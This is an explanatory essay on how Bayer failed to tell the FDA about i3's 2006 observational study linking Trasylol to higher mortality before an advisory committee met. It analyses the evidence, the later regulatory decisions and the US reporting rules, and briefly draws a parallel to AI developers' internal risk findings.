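# Bayer's withheld Trasylol safety study (2006) as a precedent for disclosing internal risk findings

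## How Bayer's finding failed to reach the FDA

Trasylol is the brand name of aprotinin, a drug that the German company Bayer sold to reduce blood loss during heart surgery. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and monitors their safety, approved it in 1993. In 2006 Bayer commissioned a study of the drug from the research firm i3 Drug Safety, and the first results linked Trasylol to more deaths and more kidney failure. Two Bayer employees had those results a week before an advisory committee of outside experts met in public to judge the drug's safety and give the FDA non-binding advice. Nobody told the committee or the FDA about the study.

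Bayer had an internal safety finding, which is a result about a product's risks that its developer knows and outsiders do not. Companies that train the most capable AI models also test their own products and hold such findings, so the details of how disclosure failed at Bayer are relevant beyond medicine.

### The drug and the doubts about it

Surgeons gave Trasylol mostly to patients having a coronary artery bypass graft, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. About 250,000 Americans received it in 2005, according to FDA figures reported in *What Did Bayer Know About Trasylol?* (Pringle, 2006). Two cheaper generic drugs, aminocaproic acid and tranexamic acid, served the same purpose.

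Bayer's case for the drug's safety rested on randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by luck. In an observational study, doctors choose each patient's treatment, and the groups may differ in other ways too. If surgeons reserve a drug for their sickest patients, those patients will do worse whatever the drug does. Statisticians call this confounding, and they can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Trials avoid this problem, but they are often too small to detect uncommon harms, and they may enroll healthier people than those who later get the drug.

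Two observational studies of Trasylol appeared in January 2006. The first, by Dennis Mangano and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covered 4,374 bypass patients at 69 medical centers. *Dangerous Deception* (Avorn, 2006) reports that patients on Trasylol in that study had more than twice the rate of kidney failure requiring dialysis, and that in uncomplicated operations they had 55% more heart attacks or heart failure and 181% more strokes or other brain damage. Mangano's group advised doctors to stop using the drug.

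Keyvan Karkouti and colleagues published the second study in the journal *Transfusion*. They compared Trasylol with tranexamic acid using propensity scores, a method for matching patients whose records suggested they were about equally likely to get either drug. Karkouti had expected Trasylol to reduce transfusions more than tranexamic acid did. They found no difference in transfusions, but more kidney dysfunction in the Trasylol group. The FDA opened a safety review, cautioned doctors in February, and later scheduled an advisory committee meeting for September 21.

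### From the first email to the preliminary report

William Taylor, a lawyer Bayer later hired to investigate, reconstructed what happened inside the company from emails and interviews. Pringle (2008) quotes his report at length in *Trasylol Fiasco* while attacking its conclusions, and most of the dates below come from those quotations.

Bayer saw Mangano's article before publication and began to prepare a response. On February 1, 2006, Ernst Weidmann, a vice president in Bayer's Global Drug Safety office, and Kuno Sprenger, a risk manager who worked with him, emailed Alexander Walker to ask about an observational study comparing Trasylol with the two generic drugs. Walker was a Harvard epidemiologist who also worked for i3. Three weeks later, Sprenger told him that Bayer expected an FDA committee meeting in late summer and asked him to present the results there. On June 2, Sprenger passed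 on Bayer's approval and asked i3 to finish in time for September 21.

The initial plan was to present the study publicly, and the date, audience and speaker were already set. Somebody at Bayer still had to tell the FDA that the study existed, and this job belonged to the regulatory staff, not to Sprenger and Weidmann. Joseph Scheeren ran global regulatory affairs. Michael Rozycki, the US director, was the company's contact with the FDA for everything related to the meeting.

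Bayer's first chance to tell the FDA about the study was a conference call on June 28. Scheeren recalled that the study was on Bayer's list of topics, but that the call ended before anyone raised it.

Bayer had a second chance to tell the FDA about the study at a face-to-face meeting on July 17. Bayer's team prepared the day before, and Sprenger described the study to the group. Paul MacCarthy, who headed US medical affairs, told Taylor that the group decided to inform the FDA the next day. The group met again at a Maryland hotel on July 17 and again agreed to tell the agency. MacCarthy, Scheeren and Rozycki were responsible for bringing up the study, but none of them did.

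Bayer also had to send the FDA a written briefing document by August 18. An i3 researcher, Seeger, had warned Sprenger in July that the results would not be ready by then, and had suggested that Bayer describe the study in the document anyway. On August 17 Seeger confirmed that the work was on schedule. Bayer submitted its document the same day and left the study out.

The subject came up again three weeks later, on September 7, when Walker wrote that i3 was ready to summarize its findings. Weidmann and Sprenger both forwarded i3's original proposal to MacCarthy, Scheeren and the head of US drug safety. Within minutes Scheeren forwarded it to Rozycki, adding that the two of them needed to discuss it. They did, and Scheeren told Taylor that he could not remember the conversation in detail, but that an "unconscious decision" "could have" been made to leave disclosure until after the committee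 had met.

The preliminary report, i3's first written results, reached Sprenger and Weidmann by September 14. They doubted its methods and sent i3 written questions on September 18, according to Bayer's own summary of Taylor's findings in Bionity's *Bayer Reports Findings of Trasylol Independent Investigation*. i3 replied on September 19. Weidmann later told Walker that email problems had kept the answers from reaching Bayer until September 22, the day after the meeting.

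### The meeting of September 21

The committee spent much of the day on the quality of the evidence. *Food and Drug Administration Meeting* (2006), the FDA's transcript of the afternoon, records Pamela Cyrus of Bayer's US medical staff presenting 45 randomized trials, with 2,249 patients on the full dose of Trasylol and 2,164 on placebo. In the Trasylol group 2.9% of patients died, compared with 2.5% in the placebo group. Creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys work poorly, went up in 9% of patients on the drug and 6.6% on placebo, a statistically significant difference. The rate of dialysis was 0.3% in both groups.

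These figures were less reassuring than they looked, because all the trials together recorded only 120 deaths, and MacCarthy conceded that Bayer had not designed them to detect a difference in mortality. William Hiatt, who chaired the committee, thought the drug was probably neutral for the heart but remarked that the estimates went "a little bit in the wrong direction." Most of the trials also dated from 1989 to 1999, and a surgeon speaking for Bayer showed that bypass patients had become sicker since.

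Several members wanted newer data. Susan Heckbert asked whether Bayer's trial database held any data on more contemporary patients. Cyrus answered that it had no randomized trials after 2001. That was accurate and addressed Heckbert's question, but Cyrus did not mention the observational study of Trasylol that she knew i3 was working on. Another member, Robert Harrington, later said that nobody had contemporary prospective studies, which follow patients forward from treatment, and urged Bayer to sponsor some.

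Committee members were openly annoyed about withheld data, but their annoyance was with Mangano, whose analysis the FDA had not been able to check independently. Pallarito reports both sides of the dispute in *Dispute highlights pitfalls in drug review process*. FDA officials complained that Mangano insisted on being present while they examined his data and wanted to limit which analyses they ran. Mangano replied that he had dropped his conditions as the meeting approached, and that the agency then turned down his offer. At the meeting, Harrington said he was "very troubled by the lack of data sharing." That morning, a Yale statistician appearing for Bayer had told the committee that Mangano's results were unreliable and had endorsed calls for independent access to them.

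By contrast, Norman Kato, a heart surgeon on the panel, praised Bayer as "almost overly transparent" and thanked the company for being so forthcoming.

By the end, most members accepted that Trasylol raised creatinine. They were not convinced that it led to dialysis, and they saw no good evidence that it caused heart attacks, heart failure or strokes. The formal question was whether the clinical data as a whole supported acceptable safety and efficacy in certain bypass patients. FDAnews' *FDA to continue evaluation of Trasylol safety* reports that eighteen members voted yes and one abstained.

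### Walker goes to the FDA

Walker had agreed in July to present the study himself. The day after the meeting he emailed Sprenger, with a copy to Weidmann, to ask why nobody had mentioned it. Weidmann answered on September 26. He cited the email problems and wrote that Bayer wanted to review the work before disclosing anything. Walker replied that the preliminary report had implications for public health, that the FDA needed it, and that Bayer should submit it by September 28.

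An FDA spokeswoman confirmed that Walker contacted the agency himself, according to an October 2006 Bloomberg News story reprinted in Chaya's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. Telling the FDA "seemed like the right thing to do," he told the reporters. Bayer called the agency on the morning of September 27 and confirmed the study's existence and its preliminary findings. By then Walker had raised his concerns with both the company and the FDA, so the call is weak evidence that Bayer would have come forward unprompted.

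In a public health advisory on September 29, the FDA told doctors that the new study, based on 67,000 hospital records, pointed to higher risks of death, kidney failure, heart failure and stroke, and that the agency had not known of these data when the committee met. It advised them to monitor patients closely and to consider using Trasylol only where reducing blood loss was essential. It also warned that the results could be confounded, because doctors might have given Trasylol to patients who were already at higher risk. Bayer made its first public statement the same day. In a release quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2006), the company said it had not shared the data at once because they were preliminary and raised questions about the patients, outcomes and methods. It conceded that failing to share them before the meeting was "a mistake."

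Avorn pointed out that i3, like Bayer, had kept the report from the FDA before the meeting. The firm knew when the committee would meet and what it would discuss, and had finished its preliminary report in time. It evidently left disclosure to Bayer, and Walker bypassed Bayer only when he learned from the public session that the company had said nothing.

### Error or concealment

Bayer quickly attributed the failure to individual error, announcing on October 13 that it had suspended two people for "a serious error in judgment" and hired Fred Fielding, a prominent Washington lawyer, to investigate. Fielding soon left to become White House counsel, and Taylor, of the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, took over. Bayer published Taylor's findings in August 2007.

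Taylor described two separate failures, one to disclose the study's results and the other to disclose that the study was under way. He found that only Weidmann and Sprenger had the preliminary report before the meeting, and that they kept it to themselves because they had serious questions about the analysis and thought disclosure premature. Senior managers had agreed that Bayer should tell the FDA about the ongoing study, but the people responsible neglected to do it. Taylor wrote that Rozycki "freely acknowledges" having let this and other tasks slip. In its summary, Bayer called this second failure "regrettable human error" and denied any intent to conceal.

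Critics doubted that Bayer had withheld the study by mistake. A *New York Times* editorial, quoted in *Bayer Excuse For Hiding Trasylol Study Not Good Enough* (Pringle, 2006), dismissed that explanation within days of the disclosure. Michael Lincoff, a committee member, called it "inconceivable" that Bayer's representatives had not known of the study or seen its relevance. Taylor's report later confirmed part of his suspicion. It lists 17 Bayer employees who knew of the study, including the chief medical officer, a senior company lawyer and both regulatory managers. Four of the 17, Cyrus, MacCarthy, Rozycki and Allen Heller, spoke for Bayer at the September meeting. Pringle argues that a list like this makes it absurd to blame two people.

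Pringle makes a good case that people at Bayer knew i3 was analyzing hospital records, but a much weaker one that they knew the analysis had come out badly. Her only evidence for the second claim is that two other Bayer employees met i3 in late August, and one of them took notes on problems with the study that resemble the questions Sprenger raised in September. Pringle infers that the two must have seen findings. They may have, but a statistician or a drug-safety specialist can spot weaknesses in how a study selects patients or defines kidney failure without seeing any results, so the notes do not show that Taylor was wrong.

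Some managers may have known that results would arrive before September 21, a possibility that matters more than either side allowed. Sprenger told Taylor that he had informed at least Scheeren and MacCarthy of this in July, and that he brought up the study's progress again at a rehearsal in August. Weidmann gave a similar account. Taylor observed that recipients of the September 7 email could not have learned from it that results were imminent. That is a fair reading of the email, but it does not address the earlier conversations. If Sprenger's memory is right, the managers preparing for the meeting had reason to ask him what i3 had found, and there is no sign that any of them did.

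Weidmann also told Taylor that he had asked Scheeren several times why the FDA still did not know, and that Scheeren answered that the regulations did not require disclosure. That answer fits badly with simple forgetfulness, because it gives a reason for not disclosing. Weidmann was under suspension and had every motive to spread the blame. But Scheeren had no such motive, and his own remark about an "unconscious decision" also suggests that he did not simply forget.

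Doubts about the study's methods hardly explain why Sprenger and Weidmann, the two drug-safety employees, did not tell even their own colleagues that a report had arrived, though such doubts are a reason to be careful about its conclusions. The report arrived a week before a meeting at which experts would spend hours arguing over the methods of another observational study. Bayer itself called the employees' decision scientifically understandable but a serious error given the pending meeting.

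Pringle's larger charge is that Bayer meant to reveal the study only if it contradicted Mangano. None of the documents she quotes records such a decision. The managers' plans to tell the FDA in June and July also came before anyone had results, which is evidence against a settled policy of hiding bad news. Still, whether or not anyone intended it, each missed chance left Bayer free to see the results before deciding whether to tell the FDA about the study.

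Bayer had hired and paid for Taylor's investigation, and patients suing the company wanted to question the lawyers who carried it out. HarrisMartin's *Federal Judge Bars Questioning of Attorneys With Regard To i3 Study* (2009) reports that in August 2009 a federal judge in Florida barred the depositions of four Zuckerman Spaeder attorneys. He cited the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. Taylor's finding that nobody intended to conceal the study therefore rests on interviews conducted by a firm that Bayer paid, and the plaintiffs could not question those four lawyers about them. The finding could still be true. The report is unflattering to several senior managers, and critics take much of their own evidence from it.

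Bayer's public apology covered less than the report did. When the advisory committee met again in September 2007, the chief medical officer, Kemal Malik, apologized in person and said that two individuals had received the results and chosen not to share them. By Pringle's account, he did not add that managers had also failed, over several months, to mention the study. Malik was on Taylor's list of people who knew about the study.

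### What Bayer changed

After the disclosure, Bayer gave the FDA the preliminary report, the draft study protocol and an outside expert's assessment of the methods. A Protocol Review Committee already approved the plans for clinical studies that Bayer sponsored. As a lasting remedy, Bayer extended the committee's oversight to six categories of research, including patient-record studies like i3's.

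The change would have put such a study in front of one more internal body. But in 2006, 17 people already knew about the i3 study, and senior managers had twice agreed to report it. Weidmann said he repeatedly asked Scheeren why the FDA still did not know, without result. At the time, Scheeren and Sprenger could withhold the results without asking anyone. Bayer's announcement of its reforms set no deadline for giving results to a regulator and named no one responsible for doing so.

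## What the study found and what disclosure would have changed

i3 worked from hospital billing records. Its database held charges for medicines, so the researchers could see who had a bypass operation, which anti-bleeding drug the operating room charged for that day, and whether the patient left the hospital alive. They compared patients who got Trasylol with patients who got an older drug. This was a practical way to study tens of thousands of people, but bills capture only part of what a surgeon knows about a patient when choosing a drug.

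The preliminary report compared 29,358 patients on Trasylol with 37,077 on other drugs, according to *Antifibrinolytics containing aprotinin, aminocaproic acid and tranexamic acid* (2013), a review by the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator. The FDA reanalyzed these data and found that the odds of dying were 1.54 times as high on Trasylol, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.38 to 1.73. When few patients die, the ratio of the odds is close to the ratio of the risks, so patients on Trasylol were about 54% more likely to die.

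The finished study came out in February 2008, with Walker among its authors. *Aprotinin during Coronary-Artery Bypass Grafting and Risk of Death* (Schneeweiss, Seeger and colleagues, 2008) compared Trasylol with aminocaproic acid alone in 78,199 patients. Of 33,517 patients on Trasylol, 1,512 died in the hospital (4.5%). Of 44,682 on aminocaproic acid, 1,101 died (2.5%). The crude death rate was therefore about 1.8 times as high with Trasylol, a difference of two deaths per 100 patients. The researchers then tried several ways to adjust for differences between the two groups.

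| Analysis | Result for Trasylol (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All patients, adjusted for 41 characteristics of patients and hospitals | Relative risk of death 1.64 (1.50 to 1.78) |
| The same, deaths in the first seven days only | Relative risk 1.78 (1.56 to 2.02) |
| Matched patients in a selected subgroup | Relative risk 1.32 (1.08 to 1.63) |
| Patients of surgeons who strongly preferred one drug | 1.59 extra deaths per 100 patients (0.14 to 3.04) |

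Adjustment lowered the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.64, so the differences visible in the records explained a little under a quarter of the excess deaths. The matched analysis halved the remaining excess. It included only patients who had full doses, whose surgeons had done at least 50 bypasses during the study, and who had surgery on the third day of their stay or later. The extra days in the hospital gave the researchers ten more characteristics to match on. Part of the drop may come from studying different patients, but part may come from the better matching, in which case the main estimate still contained some confounding.

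The last row of the table comes from an instrumental-variable analysis, which tries to avoid confounding by using something that affects which drug a patient gets but does not otherwise affect whether the patient dies. Here, that was the surgeon's usual choice of drug. If one surgeon nearly always used Trasylol and another nearly always used aminocaproic acid, a patient's drug depended mainly on who operated and hardly at all on how sick the patient was. The comparison then resembles a randomized trial, provided that the two kinds of surgeon were equally skilled and had similar patients. The estimate of 1.59 extra deaths per 100 patients is not far below the crude difference, but its confidence interval extends almost to zero.

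### Did doubts about the method justify waiting?

Bayer's questions about the study's patients, outcomes and methods were reasonable. The European Medicines Agency later noted that i3's records did not separate operations done with a heart-lung machine from those done without one, and that the groups were poorly balanced for hospital, surgeon and year. The agency also cited a supplementary analysis that the investigators had given to the companies selling the drug. This analysis found no statistically significant link between the drug and death in the first seven days, which is hard to reconcile with the published seven-day figure of 1.78. The agency's table of observational studies lists only the preliminary estimate.

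i3's result also stands apart from the others in that table. Six other observational studies of deaths around the time of surgery, none with more than 8,000 patients, produced estimates between 0.85 and 1.03. Their confidence intervals were wide. i3's matched estimate of 1.32 fits inside all of them, while the main estimate of 1.64 fits inside none. A reader who trusts the matched analysis most can therefore reconcile i3 with the rest of the evidence, at the price of a smaller risk than the headline figure.

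None of this was a good reason to keep the report from the FDA. The serious doubt was about confounding, which the FDA and its advisers were better placed to judge than two drug-safety employees at the company selling the drug. Chance was an unlikely explanation, given an interval of 1.38 to 1.73. Further work did not eliminate the finding, and the main estimate rose from 1.54 in the preliminary data to 1.64 in print. Weidmann and Sprenger could not have known in September 2006 that the finding would hold up, but they had no grounds for assuming it wouldn't.

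Bayer's own evidence on deaths was also more limited than i3's. The company's 45 trials recorded 120 deaths, against 2,613 in the published i3 study. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, examined a similar pool of 52 small studies that independent reviewers had combined to compare Trasylol with a placebo. Most had fewer than 100 patients, only seven of the 51 genuine trials had set out to study deaths, and none of those trials was large enough to detect a difference in them. David Henry, who led the review, replied that combining small trials is useful because no single one can answer the question. He accepted, though, that trials may under-report uncommon events, which would tend to hide a real risk. Placebo trials also could not show whether Trasylol was more dangerous than the two cheaper drugs available, which was the comparison that mattered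 to surgeons.

### The committee's vote

A year later, on September 12, 2007, the same advisory committee met again, jointly with a drug safety panel, to discuss deaths. This time the members had the i3 results, which were missing from the earlier meeting, and a new follow-up by Mangano, who had found that patients given Trasylol were more likely to die in the five years after surgery. They voted 15 to 1, with one abstention, to keep Trasylol on sale, according to the news report *FDA Panel Votes to Keep Bayer Drug on the Market*. Drug Topics' *FDA advisory committees vote to keep Trasylol on the market* adds that they voted 17 to 0 for more clinical studies.

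FDA staff had told the panel that the i3 study alone should not decide whether the drug was safe. Several members pointed out that no other drug was specifically approved to reduce bleeding in heart surgery. On an FDA press call that November, Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the agency's drug surveillance office, said the advisers had had trouble attributing the deaths to Trasylol even with data on 66,000 people. He said they wanted a randomized trial.

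The i3 data alone would probably not have persuaded the 2006 committee to remove the drug, since the same data and a second worrying study together did not persuade the 2007 panel. But by September 2007 the FDA had already restricted Trasylol to bypass patients at increased risk of bleeding and strengthened the warnings about kidney damage and allergic reactions. The panel also knew that a large randomized trial under way in Canada might soon give an answer. The restrictions and the trial made waiting look more reasonable than it might have a year earlier.

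Disclosure would more plausibly have changed the committee's advice on warnings. Avorn noted in *Dangerous Deception* that the committee saw no need to add any to the label in 2006. In 2007, once they had the i3 results, members wanted the label to mention a possible increase in deaths. Lincoff, who had also served on the 2006 committee, said the label needed something "to say we are worried about it." Hiatt, who chaired the 2006 meeting, took a similar view of observational studies. Pink Sheet's *Seeing the value in observational studies* quotes him arguing, two months after that meeting, that they cannot be definitive but can direct further scientific and regulatory action if others confirm them.

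The i3 study would also have given the 2006 committee at least some of the recent data Heckbert and Harrington were asking for. It was not prospective, but its patients had surgery between January 2003 and March 2006, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

A week was not long enough for the FDA to check an analysis of 67,000 records, so telling the agency in June or July that the study existed, as Bayer's managers had planned, would have helped more than handing over the report on September 14. FDA staff could then have read the protocol, asked for the data as soon as i3 had results, or moved the meeting. Bayer's silence over the summer denied them those options, and the company had no findings yet that could have excused it.

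### Doctors' choices in the meantime

Surgeons could change drugs without waiting for a committee. They learned of the study on September 29, 15 days after the report reached Bayer. The FDA said its practical advice that day was similar to what it had issued in February. The possible increase in deaths was new, and it might have swayed surgeons who had considered a temporary rise in creatinine acceptable in return for less bleeding.

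At the 2005 rate of 250,000 patients a year, roughly 10,000 Americans would have received Trasylol during the 15-day delay. If the drug caused 1.59 extra deaths per 100 patients, and if every surgeon had switched as soon as the report arrived, disclosure would have prevented about 160 deaths. The real number was probably far smaller, and may have been zero, because few surgeons would have switched overnight, use may already have fallen after the February warning, and the causal link is still in dispute. The delay was this short only because Walker spoke up. If he had not, each further month at the 2005 rate would have added about 20,000 patients whose surgeons did not know of the finding.

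### BART and the end of sales

The Canadian trial was called BART, short for Blood conservation using Antifibrinolytics: a Randomized Trial. Its investigators planned to enroll about 3,000 adults having high-risk heart surgery, such as repeat bypasses and operations on several valves. They randomly assigned patients to aprotinin, tranexamic acid or aminocaproic acid, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug they had. The trial mainly tested whether aprotinin was better at preventing massive bleeding, and deaths within 30 days were a secondary outcome.

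Aprotinin reduced serious bleeding, but the trial's safety monitors saw more deaths in the aprotinin group throughout. In October 2007 they recommended that the investigators stop giving the drug to new patients. The FDA's *Early Communication about an Ongoing Safety Review* reported that the excess in deaths had nearly reached statistical significance against each of the other drugs, and that the result supported the earlier observational studies. In the results published in 2008, which Rosén cites, patients on aprotinin were 1.53 times as likely to die as patients on the two older drugs combined (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.22).

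On November 5, 2007, Germany suspended Trasylol's license and Bayer agreed to an FDA request to stop marketing the drug in the United States. Bayer then halted sales worldwide. The FDA wanted a gradual phase-out because a sudden withdrawal might have caused shortages of the alternatives, and Bayer removed the remaining American stock in 2008. The European Medicines Agency's *Aprotinin* records that the agency's medicines committee recommended an EU-wide suspension on November 15, 2007, and that the European Commission adopted it in February 2008.

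Earlier disclosure by Bayer would hardly have changed this timetable. The FDA had the i3 results for 13 months before it asked Bayer to stop selling the drug, and it asked only after BART, which Canadian researchers were running independently of Bayer's study. At an FDA press conference on November 5, a reporter asked whether the agency should have acted sooner. John Jenkins, director of its Office of New Drugs, answered that as recently as September the advisers had overwhelmingly wanted the drug to stay available. Rosén thinks Bayer would have withdrawn it earlier if the FDA and others had taken the observational studies more seriously. He may be right, but his complaint is about how much weight the FDA gave evidence it already had.

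### Regulators change their minds

The European Medicines Agency later found problems with BART, the trial that ended Trasylol's sales. When it reviewed the final data, it found that the investigators had left patients out of the analysis without a good explanation, carried out an unplanned interim analysis, and apparently changed the definition of part of the main outcome. A recount that included 103 patients missing from the published death figures gave 47 deaths among 809 patients on aprotinin (5.8%), 34 among 808 on tranexamic acid (4.2%) and 32 among 814 on aminocaproic acid (3.9%). The difference between aprotinin and each of the older drugs was not statistically significant. When the two older drugs are combined, as in the published analysis, the death rate on aprotinin was about 1.43 times theirs (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.06). This result was weaker than the published one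 but still pointed towards harm.

The agency also had a possible explanation for the extra deaths. Patients on a heart-lung machine need heparin, a drug that stops their blood from clotting, and staff check its effect by timing how long a blood sample takes to clot. Aprotinin lengthens the clotting time in some of these tests, so staff may think a patient has had enough heparin when the patient has not. In BART, patients on aprotinin had received less heparin, particularly at the hospitals where patients died. If this explanation is right, some patients on aprotinin died from clots that proper monitoring would have prevented.

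Canada lifted its suspension in 2011. In February 2012 the European agency recommended lifting the EU suspension for adults at high risk of major blood loss who were having a bypass and no other heart surgery. It required companies to supply the drug only to hospitals that agreed to record its use in a registry.

Ten members of the agency's committee signed a dissent in May 2013. They argued that the heparin figures did not fully match the pattern of deaths across hospitals, and that aprotinin reduced massive bleeding so well that it should have saved lives in BART. They thought a real increase in deaths was still a likely explanation, and that only a large new trial could settle the matter.

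Meybohm, Herrmann and colleagues (2013), in *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, also objected to the European decision. They pooled 31 studies with 33,501 patients, too few to have included the whole i3 study. Compared with the older drugs, aprotinin was associated with 58% more early deaths in low-risk surgery and 42% more in intermediate-risk surgery, with no clear difference in high-risk surgery. Their low-risk group consisted mainly of patients having bypass surgery alone, the operation for which Europe had brought the drug back. The differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. The researchers also classed whole studies by type of surgery, so some patients at high risk of bleeding may have been in the low-risk group.

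Results since the drug's return have been more reassuring, though they are again observational. The European registry collected records from 83 heart centers, and its analysts found no discernible increase in deaths or kidney injury, according to Latif (2026), in *Use of Aprotinin in a Patient With a Renal Transplant*. Smaller reports provide little evidence either way. In *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients*, Makam, Balaji and colleagues (2024) matched 48 patients given aprotinin with 48 others at a British hospital that resumed using the drug in 2019. Five patients in the aprotinin group died, compared with two in the other group, but the difference could easily be chance, and the aprotinin patients were still sicker after matching. European surgeons continue to use aprotinin in selected cases. Latif, an anesthetist in Dublin, gave half the usual dose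 to a man with a transplanted kidney who needed a second bypass. The man's kidney function worsened for several days and then recovered.

### Why the duty does not depend on the result

i3 may have been wrong about Trasylol, or right about only some patients. Bayer should have handed over the report in either case. In September 2006 nobody knew whether the findings would hold up, and regulators were still divided over the drug seven years later. If companies had to report only the findings that would hold up, each would have to decide for itself which ones those were, with its own sales at stake.

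One argument against disclosing early findings is that they can frighten people away from a useful product. Makam and colleagues cite research showing that deaths among high-risk heart patients rose after aprotinin left the market. If its absence was the cause, the suspension did harm. But regulators suspended the drug because of interim results from the BART trial, before they had seen the full data. When the FDA received the i3 report, it published the finding with a warning about confounding, advised caution, and left the drug on sale. The agency was still free to decide how to respond after disclosure. Outside reviewers with access to fuller data found the problems in BART, and the FDA could likewise reanalyze i3's work only after receiving it.

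## What the law required and who could enforce it

Two FDA regulations in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) set out what a company must report about a drug already on sale. 21 CFR 314.80 covers adverse drug experiences, which are harmful events in people who took the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. 21 CFR 314.81 covers most other reports, including an annual one. Bayer probably did not break either rule by withholding the i3 study until after September 21, 2006.

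### The 15-day rule

Section 314.80 requires a company to promptly review safety information from any source, including epidemiological studies and unpublished papers. The company must report any serious and unexpected event as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after learning of it. Death and hospitalization count as serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. The amendment history in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the government's online text of the rule, shows no change between March 2004 and March 2009, so the 2004 version applied to Bayer.

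The i3 findings fitted this rule badly. It is built around events in individual patients, such as a kidney failure after surgery that a doctor reports to the company. i3 had compared death rates among some 66,000 people, and nobody could attribute a particular death to Trasylol. The rule also exempts events found in a company's own postmarketing study, unless the company itself concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused them. Weidmann and Sprenger doubted i3's methods and had reached no such conclusion.

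Even if the 15-day limit applied, it would not have required Bayer to disclose the report before the committee met. Bayer had the report by September 14, so the deadline would have been September 29, eight days after the meeting. Bayer called the FDA on September 27. The FDA could have argued that "as soon as possible" meant sooner than 15 days when a safety meeting was a week away, but the rule has no provision about meetings.

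The fastest reporting duty therefore applied to individual reports, the evidence least useful for judging whether Trasylol killed people. Dal Pan, the FDA's head of drug surveillance, said on the agency's November 2007 press call that such reports are generally unhelpful for this purpose. Some patients die after heart surgery whatever drug they receive, and a single report cannot show whether the drug caused a death.

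### The annual report

Section 314.81 covered the i3 study much more clearly. A company must send the FDA a report within 60 days of each anniversary of a drug's approval, including the status of any postmarketing study performed "by, or on behalf of, the applicant", according to eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*. The report must also summarize significant new information that might affect the drug's safety. Bayer therefore had to mention the i3 study eventually, and the preliminary findings were significant enough to belong in the summary. However, a company doesn't have to summarize the full results of an unpublished clinical trial until the trial is completed, which under the rule means one year after it ends.

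The weakness of the annual report is that a company starting a study just after the anniversary of a drug's approval has about 14 months before it must tell the FDA. A report covering the i3 study would have been due before the September meeting only if Trasylol's approval anniversary fell in roughly June or July. The FDA can demand an earlier report in writing, but officials have little reason to ask if they do not know about a study.

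Weidmann told Taylor that Scheeren, Bayer's head of regulatory affairs, had said the regulations did not require disclosure. If Scheeren said this, he was probably right if he meant disclosure before the meeting, but wrong if he meant that Bayer never had to disclose the study, because of the annual report requirement. Bayer also claimed to hold itself to a higher standard than the regulations required. Its summary of Taylor's findings, published by Bionity, mentions an internal policy of transparency with the FDA on these issues.

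### Who could punish a breach

The FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to submit the reports that section 314.80 requires. It can also investigate suspected fraud and pursue criminal prosecution. It seems to have taken none of these steps over the i3 study. In 2010 Bayer told the federal court handling patients' lawsuits that the FDA had never found it in breach of the disclosure rules for Trasylol. Judge Donald Middlebrooks recorded the statement in *In Re Trasylol Products Liability Litigation* (2010), and the FDA appears to have made no such finding since.

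In 2022, Bayer agreed to pay $40 million to settle alleged violations of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, in connection with Trasylol and two other drugs, the US Department of Justice announced. Laurie Simpson, a former marketing employee, had accused Bayer of paying hospitals and doctors kickbacks to use Trasylol and of promoting it for unapproved uses. She also alleged that the company played down the drug's risks, according to Whistleblower Network News. Bayer admitted no wrongdoing and called the settlement a business decision, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The case did not establish that Bayer had broken the FDA's reporting rules.

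Patients suing Bayer wanted to tell juries that the company had kept information from the FDA. Bayer asked Middlebrooks to exclude this evidence, relying on *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision. The plaintiffs in *Buckman* blamed their injuries on bone screws implanted in their spines. They sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer through the approval process, arguing that the consultant had lied to the FDA and that the agency would not otherwise have allowed the screws on the market.

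The Court ruled that federal law blocks such "fraud-on-the-FDA" claims. It reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and must balance several aims in using them, a balance that lawsuits in state courts could upset. The Court also worried that if a state jury could later condemn a submission the FDA had accepted, companies would protect themselves by sending the agency information it did not need, which its staff would then have to read.

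The plaintiffs in the Trasylol cases sued for ordinary negligence and failure to warn, not for fraud on the FDA, and wanted to use Bayer's silence as evidence. Middlebrooks nevertheless ruled for Bayer. Section 314.80 requires a company to report to the FDA, not to patients or their doctors, so violating it does not show that the company breached a duty to the patient. Under the federal drug statute, only the federal government can sue to enforce the reporting duty.

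The plaintiffs replied that a drug company informs doctors both directly and through the FDA, and that Bayer had blocked the second route. They promised not to speculate about what the agency would have done. Middlebrooks answered that their argument depended on such speculation, because withholding information from the FDA could have harmed a patient only if the agency would otherwise have passed it on to doctors or changed the label. He concluded that evidence of a failure to inform the FDA was generally irrelevant to the patients' claims and therefore inadmissible.

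Middlebrooks's order still allowed patients to prove what Bayer knew about Trasylol's dangers and what it had failed to tell them and their doctors. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court had held that FDA approval of a label does not protect a company from an ordinary failure-to-warn claim. Middlebrooks also reserved the right to change his ruling during a trial. He doubted Bayer's plan to show juries what it had submitted to win approval, because jurors might guess at how the FDA had weighed each item.

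Courts disagreed about how broadly *Buckman* applied. Michigan law protects makers of FDA-approved drugs from injury suits unless they withheld information that would have changed the agency's decision. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that patients could not use this exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud. The Second Circuit disagreed because the patients brought traditional injury claims and needed evidence of withholding only to defeat the company's defense. The Supreme Court split evenly on the Second Circuit's decision, which left the question open. Middlebrooks found the Sixth Circuit's reasoning more persuasive.

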